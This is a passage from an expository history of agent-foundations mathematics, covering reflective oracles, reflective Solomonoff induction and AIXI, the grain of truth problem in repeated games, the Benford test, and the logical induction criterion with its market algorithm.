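In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way to put a predictor into its own hypothesis class, using an oracle that answers some questions at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed the oracle for game theory in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Game theorists begin with a list of the players, but real players are physical things in the world, so the three researchers wanted each player to treat the others as an ordinary part of its environment.

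This fails if the players are ordinary programs. If each tries to predict its opponent by running the opponent's source code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision. A halting oracle doesn't help, because a machine with one can't in general predict another machine with one.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Let $T$ be a program that can flip coins and consult an oracle $O$. Given $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, the oracle answers, roughly, whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$. Since $T$ may consult the same oracle, the right answer can depend on what the oracle answers.

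The oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there is a number $q$ with

$$P\big(T^O(x)=1\big)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-P\big(T^O(x)=0\big)$$

such that the oracle always answers yes when $p<q$ and always answers no when $p>q$. When $p$ is exactly $q$, it may answer at random, with fresh randomness for each call.

If $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, the two ends of this range coincide, and $q$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1. If $T$ may run forever, $q$ can have more than one possible value. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. Then $q$ can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. If $q$ is 0.4, the oracle splits the 0.2 probability of never stopping equally between the two outputs, and so treats $T$ as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

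A program can find $q$ by querying the oracle at $p=1/2$, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty queries narrow $q$ down to within a millionth. This search never runs $T$, so it works even if $T$ never stops. If $T$ takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next one, multiplying the completed probabilities of successive bits gives a proper probability measure over infinite sequences. The oracle can turn every such program into a measure this way, even one that sometimes fails to output a bit.

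### A program that contradicts the oracle

A program can use a standard technique to access its own source code, ask the oracle about itself with $p=1/2$, and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes (counted as 1) with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

If $1-r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then $r$ would be 1 and the program would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If $1-r$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So $r$ must be 1/2. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, which is exactly the boundary case where the oracle may answer at random.

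If the program instead queries the oracle about $p=0.3$, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and that the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7. The sentence $G$ in the probabilistic logic of 2013 similarly avoided contradiction by having probability exactly 0.3. The program can't determine that it is on the boundary, because a search for $q$ keeps narrowing the range but never confirms an exact value.

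### Why reflective oracles exist

The oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point theorem. Imagine two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. The other lists, for each program at each point in its run, a probability that it will output 1. Most pairs of tables are inconsistent, so we define what counts as a correction of a given pair:

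- For a question about $T$ and $p$, the corrected probability of a yes is 1 if the old tables put $T$ above $p$, 0 if they put it below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they put it exactly at $p$.
- For a program, we look one step ahead. If it stops with output 1 or 0, the corrected entry is 1 or 0. If it flips a coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two states that can follow. If it consults the oracle, the entry is an average weighted by the old probability of a yes.

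A pair of tables that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. The proof is by induction on the number of steps that the programs run.

A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1952 guarantees that such a pair exists. One of its conditions is that the corrections have no gaps, meaning that a limit of corrections is a correction of the limit. Allowing random answers satisfies this condition. For the program that contradicts the oracle, the corrected probability of a yes is 1 if $r$ is below 1/2 and 0 if $r$ is above it. The graph therefore jumps over the diagonal, the line where the old and corrected values are equal. Because any answer is permitted at $r=1/2$, a vertical line fills the jump and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

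### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding the oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all questions in a fixed order. At stage $k$, it assigns each of the first $k$ questions a probability of a yes, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, then runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps each. If a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the assigned answer must be a certain yes. If it outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$, the answer must be a certain no. If the assignment passes these checks, the algorithm refines it slightly and adds the next question. If no refinement passes, it backtracks.

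The search never runs out of candidates, because some reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass at every stage. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the algorithm revises it only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

So no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it could use the limit-computable oracle to compute the probability that this oracle answers yes to a question, because a machine that decides halting can compute any limit-computable number to any accuracy. A program could do this for a question about its own output and then output the less likely answer. Its output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, but the program would output the opposite.

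Other reflective oracles are more powerful. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never stops. One such measure gives probability 1 to the sequence of correct answers to the halting problem.

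### Reflective Solomonoff induction

The ordinary universal prior's predictions are harder to compute than its hypotheses. To close this gap, *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces ordinary programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. For a fixed oracle $O$, the hypotheses are the completed measures of all such programs. They include every computable measure. A list of the programs is also a list of the hypotheses, so there is no need to identify the faulty programs.

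The predictor $\xi$ should dominate all these hypotheses and also be one of them. The difficulty is the division that turns a prior into predictions. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a program $Q$ that consults the oracle about itself. Given the bits $x$ so far, $Q$ finds its own completed probabilities for those bits and multiplies them to get $\xi(x)$. It then outputs the next bit $b$ with probability

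$$\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(xb),$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, for example $2^{-K(\nu)}$. An algorithm can approach the sum from below, and the oracle gives the denominator to any accuracy, so an algorithm can also approach the whole expression from below. That is enough for a coin-flipping program to output $b$ with this probability. The definition is not circular, because $\xi(x)$ involves only earlier bits.

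The expression may add up to less than 1 over the two possible bits. In that case $Q$ sometimes runs forever, and the oracle assigns the missing probability. Completion never lowers the probability of a bit, so

$$\xi(xb)=\xi(x)\,\xi(b\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)\;\ge\;w_\nu\,\nu(xb)$$

for every $\nu$ in the class. This is dominance, and $\xi$ is itself in the class because it is the completed measure of $Q$.

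Putnam's construction no longer defeats the predictor. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether $Q$ gives a probability above 1/2 that the next bit is 1, and writes the opposite of the answer. This program can consult $O$, so it has some positive weight $w$. Whenever $\xi$'s forecast is not exactly 1/2, the program's bit is certain and the forecast misses by more than 1/2, so the squared error is above 1/4. The bound on prediction error limits the expected total squared error to $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. The expected number of such misses is therefore less than $2\ln(1/w)$, or about 28 for a weight of $2^{-20}$. With probability one, the misses eventually stop and every later forecast is exactly 1/2. The program's bits then come from the oracle's random answers, and their probabilities also converge to 1/2.

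In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) constructs a predictor that fits its hypothesis class more closely. The class contains exactly the hypotheses that an algorithm can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also uses $\xi$ to handle the problem of selected bits, by treating a partial pattern as an incomplete model.

### Reflective AIXI

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict. In reflective AIXI, each environment is a completed measure over percepts, given the agent's actions. With the oracle, the agent can compute the value of each action to any desired accuracy by looking only finitely far ahead, because future rewards are discounted.

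The oracle also removes the difficulty that ties between actions cause for an ordinary algorithm. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(a)-V(b)\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. It takes action $a$ if the answer is yes and $b$ if it is no. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the agent chooses $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. For more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

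An exactly optimal policy is therefore computable with the oracle. The class of environments includes worlds that contain another reflective AIXI or a copy of the agent's own policy. If the oracle is limit computable, so is the policy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a stronger computability result than anyone has shown for exactly optimal AIXI. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agents.

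### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads.

For the first player, heads is worth $h_2$ and tails $1-h_2$. The formula for comparing two actions gives $\tfrac12(1+h_2-(1-h_2))=h_2$, so this player asks whether $h_2$ is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. For the second player, heads is worth $1-h_1$ and tails $h_1$, so this player asks whether $1-h_1$ is above 1/2.

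If $h_2$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and $h_2$ would be 0. If $h_2$ were below 1/2, the first player would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and $h_2$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so $h_2$ is 1/2. If $h_1$ were anything other than 1/2, the second player would get a deterministic answer from the oracle and $h_2$ would be 0 or 1, so $h_1$ is 1/2 too. All the randomness comes from the oracle, and neither player decides to randomize.

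These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a one-shot game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In this setting each player already has a correct model of the other, so neither has to learn anything.

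### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who have to learn each other's strategies while repeating the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees the others' moves. They start with a prior over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule and always play optimally given their beliefs. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies that the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive weight a grain of truth.

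The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on their prior. The class of strategies must also contain the optimal strategy for a player who is uncertain which strategy in the class the other player is using. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the other player does. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, the best response is also in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on. If we add the strategy "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last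 move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

Before reflective oracles, the only known classes of strategies that contained optimal strategies for priors over their own members were small, and several proofs showed that a larger class could not have various desirable properties. The class of Leike and colleagues consists of all strategies that a program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. It also contains an optimal strategy for every prior over the class, provided an algorithm can approach the prior's weights from below. This is because the Bayesian mixture is in the class and a program can use the oracle to find the best response to it.

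They wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies immediately if the players know the game and that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three authors from 2016, say that the earlier paper did not prove this or construct the class of strategies properly. They supply the proof and find that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. If each player in any computable repeated game uses the dominant mixture over the class as their belief about each opponent and plays optimally, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability one, play eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

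This does not contradict the impossibility proofs. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for many games, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions together, and the reflective class violates one of them. That condition requires that, for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomizing strategy makes with at least some fixed positive probability. One strategy in the reflective class asks the oracle in round $t$ what the $t$-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list of programs, so in some round it makes a move that the strategy doing the opposite has no chance of making.

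Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both moves have exactly the same value. If someone changes the payoffs by small random real numbers, such ties have probability zero. The players then don't randomize, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't cover such changes, because the class is countable and arbitrary real numbers lie outside it, and that the oracle can produce exact ties through the way it completes programs that never stop. This answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on the oracle arranging exact ties.

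### Learning an unknown game

If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough for them to reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the time, while the other always shows heads and wins one-third of the time. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to receiving nothing forever if they ever depart from their own pattern. Neither tests this belief, so they never reach an equilibrium, even though both priors give the true environment positive weight.

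Leike and colleagues therefore turn to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the earlier example with two levers, AIXI stayed with the safe lever if the environment in which the risky lever pays had a weight below 1/4. A Thompson sampler that gives this environment a weight of 0.1 still draws it one time in ten. It then pulls the risky lever and learns whether it pays.

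Leike and other colleagues had shown that the expected shortfall of a Thompson sampler, compared with the best possible policy from the same point on, tends to 0. It follows that if every player uses this method with the reflective class, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player could gain $\varepsilon$ or more by switching strategy also tends to 0. This holds in any computable game, including games that never repeat, and the players don't need to know how many others there are or that any exist. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the strategies.

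However, this result can't use the usual universal prior. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle can compute Thompson sampling if the prior's weights are computable and sum to exactly 1. The universal prior's weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, sum to less than 1, so a draw may fail to return any environment. An oracle can complete a mixture of hypotheses, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know how to make it complete the individual weights so that they sum to 1.

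Convergence to equilibrium is also a limited guarantee. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The players learn to respond well only in situations that occur. The theorem compares each player with the best policy from the current point on, so a player who has already ruined their prospects by exploring can still count as nearly optimal.

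### One shared oracle with free answers

There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each driver asks an oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left. If they use the same oracle, both keep left with one reflective oracle, both keep right with another, and each chooses at random with a third. If they use different oracles, the first driver may be certain that the second will keep left, while the second is certain that the first will keep right. They then crash, although each acts rationally according to their own oracle.

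All the results about games therefore assume that the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts only itself, and Meulemans and colleagues later proposed an oracle based on induction for that case.

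The oracle also answers computational questions without using any computing time. A program that prints 1 if the googolth digit of pi is odd has a deterministic output, so one call to the oracle settles the digit's parity. A reasoner with this oracle is logically omniscient about every computation that finishes. Wyeth and Hutter consider the lack of computational limits the one serious drawback of reflective AIXI, and they say it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

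Approximating the oracle doesn't provide a theory of logical uncertainty. At stage $k$, the algorithm of Leike and colleagues runs each program for only $k$ steps. Until the digit program finishes, the algorithm's check accepts either yes or no with complete certainty, and the search doesn't favour the answer that is more likely to be right.

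## 2015 to 2016: logical induction

A sensible reasoner guessing the result of a program that is still running would check how similar programs have turned out and keep its guesses consistent with each other. In 2015 and 2016, Garrabrant and others working with MIRI achieved these two aims separately, then found a single condition that implies both.

### The Benford test

According to Benford's law, a fraction $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$ of the numbers in many collections start with the digit $d$. For the digit 1 this is about 0.301. The law provably holds for the powers of 3. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) bases a test on a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is $3^3=27$ and the second is $3^{27}=7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$. The third is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each a 3, so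 nobody is ever likely to find out its first digit.

To pass, a program must quickly assign a probability to "the first digit of the $n$-th number is 1", and these probabilities must tend to 0.301 as $n$ grows. A programmer could simply write 0.301 into the code, so there is also a generalized test. It covers every easily recognized sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability $p$. "Looks like" has a precise meaning here. Let a fast program of $k$ bits select some of the sentences. Among the first $m$ that it selects, the fraction of true ones must stay within

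$$c\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln m}{m}}$$

of $p$, for some constant $c$. Real coin flips meet this condition with probability one.

The algorithm that passes the generalized test scores each candidate probability $P$ for a sentence by

$$\max_Y\;\min_X\;\max\left(K(X),\;\frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\ln\ln Q}}\right)$$

and outputs the candidate with the lowest score. $Y$ and $X$ are short programs that each pick out a class of sentences containing the one in question, and $K$ is a program's length. $Q$ is the number of sentences in both classes that the algorithm has had time to settle, and $F$ is the fraction of them that are true. We can think of $Y$ as an objection to $P$, and of $X$ as a reply that narrows the class. If 3,010 of 10,000 settled sentences are true, the fraction in the formula is about $13.4/K(Y)$ for $P=0.5$ but only $0.07/K(Y)$ for $P=0.3$.

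Let $Z$ be the program that picks out the coin-like sequence. If $P$ is close to $p$, the reply $X=Z$ keeps the score below a fixed constant, because no $Y$ picks out a part of the sequence where the frequency is far from $p$. If $P$ is far from $p$, the objection $Y=Z$ succeeds. Every simple reply leaves a class in which the frequency is still about $p$, so the score grows as more sentences are settled, and a complicated reply has a large $K(X)$. So a $P$ close to $p$ eventually has the lowest score.

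Passing the original test depends on the unproved assumption that the first digits of the towers have no pattern a fast program could use. The third number is already too large to compute, so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

### Inductive coherence

This algorithm treats each sentence separately. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For a given input, the algorithm might assign probability 0.5 to the claim that the output is 0, based on one class of sentences, 0.4 to the claim that it is 1, based on another class, and 0.3 to the claim that it is 2, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1. The generalized test rules this out only if the truth values look like coin flips, and partly predictable programs don't behave that way.

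In 2016 Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others started from the logical relations instead. They called a reasoner inductively coherent if its probabilities $P_n$ at time $n$ meet three conditions, which *Logical Induction* summarizes:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. $P_n(\varphi_n)$ converges whenever a fast program can list the sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ and each provably implies the next, as "the program halts within $n$ steps" implies "the program halts within $n+1$ steps".
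3. If a fast program can list triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, then the three probabilities for the $n$-th triple at time $n$ add up to a number that tends to 1.

The third condition applies long before anyone can find out which of the three sentences is true. Together, the conditions imply that the probabilities become coherent in the limit, but they don't involve frequencies. For example, requiring the probabilities of the nine possible first digits of a tower to add up to 1 does not favour 0.301 over 1/9 for the digit 1.

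In 2015, Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether one program could both pass the generalized test and converge to coherent probabilities. Simply rescaling 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to add up to 1 would not work, because the results, about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, no longer match the frequencies that the algorithm found. Each of the three claims is also logically related to infinitely many other sentences, whose probabilities would then have to change too. Undecidable sentences cause another problem, because a class of them never provides a frequency, and it was unclear whether the algorithm's probabilities for them converged at all.

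### Limiting the bookmaker

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability with an argument about betting. If your probabilities violate those laws and you accept bets at the corresponding odds, a bookmaker can offer you a Dutch book, a combination of bets on which you lose whatever happens. This standard is too strict when the bets are about logic, because anyone who has calculated a digit of pi can win money from anyone who hasn't. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor kept the betting framework but limited what the bookmaker can do.

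"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence $\varphi$ is worth 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for every sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The prices must be computable.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\dots$, where $D_n$ contains everything proved by day $n$. For example, $D_n$ could contain all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

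The bookmakers are called traders. A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day $n$ in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in $n$. The strategy lists finitely many sentences, with a formula for the number of shares of each to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas may use all prices through day $n$, but the number of shares must depend continuously on the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one otherwise, so it would trade at every possible price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. Continuity also prevents paradoxes about sentences that refer to their own price.

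The remaining question is how much a trader's shares are worth before anyone knows which sentences are true. A plausible world on day $n$ is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys propositional logic and makes everything in $D_n$ true. It may contain contradictions that nobody has discovered yet. Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the money paid or received, and let $W(\cdot)$ be their value in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

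$$\Big\{\,W\big(T_1+\dots+T_n\big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses stay limited, and its possible gains don't. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. This is the logical induction criterion.

For example, suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. Until a proof appears on day $t$, all of the trader's shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, but it never risks more than $0.50\,t$. After that, the trader gains 0.50 every day, so it exploits the market.

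A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose that "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader buys 10 shares of $\varphi$ at 0.20 and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 0.30, which costs 5 in total. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" has been proved, the trader's shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. The trader can repeat the purchase while the prices stay the same.

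### Pricing a distant digit of pi

Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the $d_n$-th digit of pi is 7", where the positions $d_n$ grow so fast that nobody can calculate the digit by day $n$. Suppose that about a tenth of these sentences are true, and that no fast method can predict which ones. If the market always prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.50 on day $n$, a trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 of these sentences takes in 500. About 100 of the sentences are true, so the trader pays out about 100 and keeps about 400.

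But the trader also has to limit its losses. If it sells all 1,000 shares before any of the digits is known, it has lost 500 in the plausible world where every digit is 7. If it kept selling faster than the deductive process settles the digits, its worst possible loss would grow without bound and it would not count as exploiting the market. So it can never have more than one share outstanding on unsettled digits, and has to wait for that digit to be settled before selling another.

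The proof for the general case uses such a trader. Let $p$ be the long-run fraction of true sentences, here 0.1, and suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is above $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days. The trader sells

$$s_n=(\text{1 minus the shares outstanding})\times r_n$$

shares of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$, where $r_n$ rises steadily from 0 at a price of $p+\varepsilon/2$ to 1 at a price of $p+\varepsilon$. This gradual rise makes the strategy continuous. Let $S_n=s_1+\dots+s_n$ be the total sold so far.

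The trader has taken in at least $(p+\varepsilon/2)S_n$, because it never sells below that price. Once $n$ is large enough, at most $(p+\varepsilon/4)S_n$ of the shares it sold are in sentences that are really true. In a plausible world, the unsettled sentences might all be true as well, which costs at most 1 more. In every plausible world its net worth is therefore at least

$$\big(p+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)S_n-\big(p+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big)S_n-1=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\,S_n-1 .$$

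If the price exceeded $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days, the trader could always sell again, because every sentence is eventually settled. $S_n$ would then grow without limit, and so would the trader's net worth. This cannot happen with a logical inductor, so the price can exceed $p+\varepsilon$ on only finitely many days.

At a price of 0.12, the trader would gain only about 20 per 1,000 shares, but its total gains would still grow without limit. At 0.08, a trader could buy 1,000 shares for 80 and get back about 100. The price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ must therefore tend to 0.10. The price of each $\varphi_n$ later moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process settles the digit.

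The step about true sentences requires a strong form of unpredictability. The trader uses prices to decide how much to sell, so the fraction of true sentences has to be $p$ even among sentences that a fast program selects using the market's prices. This assumption seems reasonable for the digits of pi, but nobody has proved it.

Under the same assumption about the power towers, the price of "the first digit is 1" tends to 0.301. The Benford test also sets a time limit, which the theorem does not cover.

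### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* contains an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. It has three parts.

The first part gives traders budgets. For a trader and a budget $b$, it checks every plausible world and scales down each day's trade so that the trader can't lose more than $b$ in total. If the trader has 4 left in some world and its next trade could lose 8 there, it can make only half of that trade. If it runs out of money in some plausible world, it has to stop. Profits let it make larger trades. A trader that would never lose as much as $b$ trades exactly as before.

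The second part, called the trading firm, combines all the traders. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. But the firm can list all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program when it reaches the time that the polynomial allows. Every trader appears somewhere on this list. The firm also can't know how much a trader might need to risk, so it runs each one with every budget 1, 2, 3 and so on. On day $n$ it trades

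$$\sum_{k\le n}\;\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b},$$

where $B_n^{k,b}$ is the trade of the $k$-th trader with budget $b$. The second sum is infinite, but above a certain size the budgets no longer restrict anything and the terms differ only in their weights, so the firm can compute it.

The firm can never lose more than $\sum_{k,b}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$. If the $k$-th trader exploits the market and never loses as much as $b$, the firm gets a share $2^{-k-b}$ of its profits and loses at most 2 on everything else. So if any trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

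The third part finds prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm's strategy for the day determines how many shares of each sentence it would buy at any given prices. An adjustment adds that number to the sentence's price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Only finitely many sentences are involved and the adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only if it costs 1 and sells it only if it costs 0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

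Suppose the firm consists of two traders with weights 1/2 and 1/4 that trade in one sentence. At price $x$, the first wants to buy $0.9-x$ shares and the second $0.3-x$, where a negative number is a sale. The firm's total demand is

$$\tfrac12(0.9-x)+\tfrac14(0.3-x)=0.525-0.75\,x,$$

which is zero at $x=0.7$. At that price, the first trader buys 0.1 shares from the second after weighting, and the firm as a whole does nothing. If the sentence turns out to be false, the first trader loses money and its budgets begin to restrict it, so it has less influence on later prices.

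The exact fixed point may include irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ in every world. Over all days, the firm gains at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no trader does.

Proofs affect the prices in this algorithm indirectly. The step that sets the prices never uses proofs, and it protects the market in every world, including impossible ones. The deductive process rules out worlds, which changes how much money each trader has left and thereby affects prices.

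Solomonoff induction also combines many programs, but each program has to assign probabilities to all the data. A trader can contribute much less. For example, if the prices of $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" add up to 0.8, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what $\varphi$ means. However, it is hard to see why the algorithm arrives at a particular price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the algorithm's way of updating is not very transparent and may leave room for a more principled account.

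### Convergence and coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges. If a price fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high. The trader would gain at least 0.20 per round while never owning more than one share. This argument does not depend on which theorems appear or in what order, so Demski's troll can't keep the prices swinging forever.

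The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose $\varphi$ and $\psi$ provably cannot both be true, but in the limit "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" costs 0.60 while $\varphi$ costs 0.40 and $\psi$ costs 0.30. A trader can buy a share of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" and sell one share each of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ for a gain of 0.10. The payout on the share it bought always covers what it owes on the shares it sold, so it can repeat this every day without risk. Similar traders force the limiting price of every provable sentence to 1 and of every refutable sentence to 0.

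The probability of an undecidable sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8 and so on. The trader would spend no more than 1 in total but would own more and more shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which each share is worth 1.

Demski's random-theory prior from 2012 already had a computable approximation that is coherent in the limit, so computability and coherence in the limit are not the main advance of logical induction. Like that prior, logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, and a theorem of Sawin and Demski shows that they can't.

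### Learning patterns before the proofs

The advance is in what the prices are like before the proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program can write down a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$, all of which are provable, however long the proofs may be. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1 .$$

Suppose the earlier program, which outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, is very slow and no single proof covers all inputs. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Writing $\varphi_n$ takes almost no time, but proving it means running the program, and the proof may not appear until day $2^n$. The market still has to give $\varphi_n$ a price close to 1 by day $n$, once $n$ is large enough. If $n=100$ is large enough, this would be about $10^{30}$ days before the proof.

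The argument from the previous example also proves this theorem, with $p=1$ and a trader that buys instead of sells. The trader buys whenever the price is below $1-\varepsilon$, and every share pays out once its sentence is proved. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the pattern, because the firm's list contains every fast program. One of the traders on it therefore buys exactly these sentences, and it makes money for as long as they are underpriced.

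*Logical Induction* compares this to the relationship between the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had proved enough of Ramanujan's conjectures, he had reason to trust the next ones before he could prove them.

The exact schedule of checking the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ hardly matters. If a fast program can list the sentences, it can also list every second one, or only those at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on. The theorem applies to those lists too, so the market eventually prices $\varphi_{n^2}$ correctly by day $n$. By another theorem, prices stay close to 1 once they get there.

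The market's prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences that it can't yet settle. For the same program, the prices on day $n$ of "the output on input $n$ is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" have a sum that tends to 1. If the sum were 1.2, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of 1.20 and later pay out exactly 1. The same holds for any linear relation that a fast program can write down. For example, if exactly three of seven claims about each input are true, the sum of their prices tends to 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

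Logical inductors are therefore inductively coherent, and they also learn the right frequencies when truth values look random. The market combines these properties because traders that use frequencies and traders that use logical relations bet on the same prices. In the earlier example with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the probabilities can't all stay unchanged, and each trader's influence on the result depends on its record.

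### Calibration

The theorems so far show that the market finds patterns. Calibration concerns whether its beliefs are reliable. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of the claims they give a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true.

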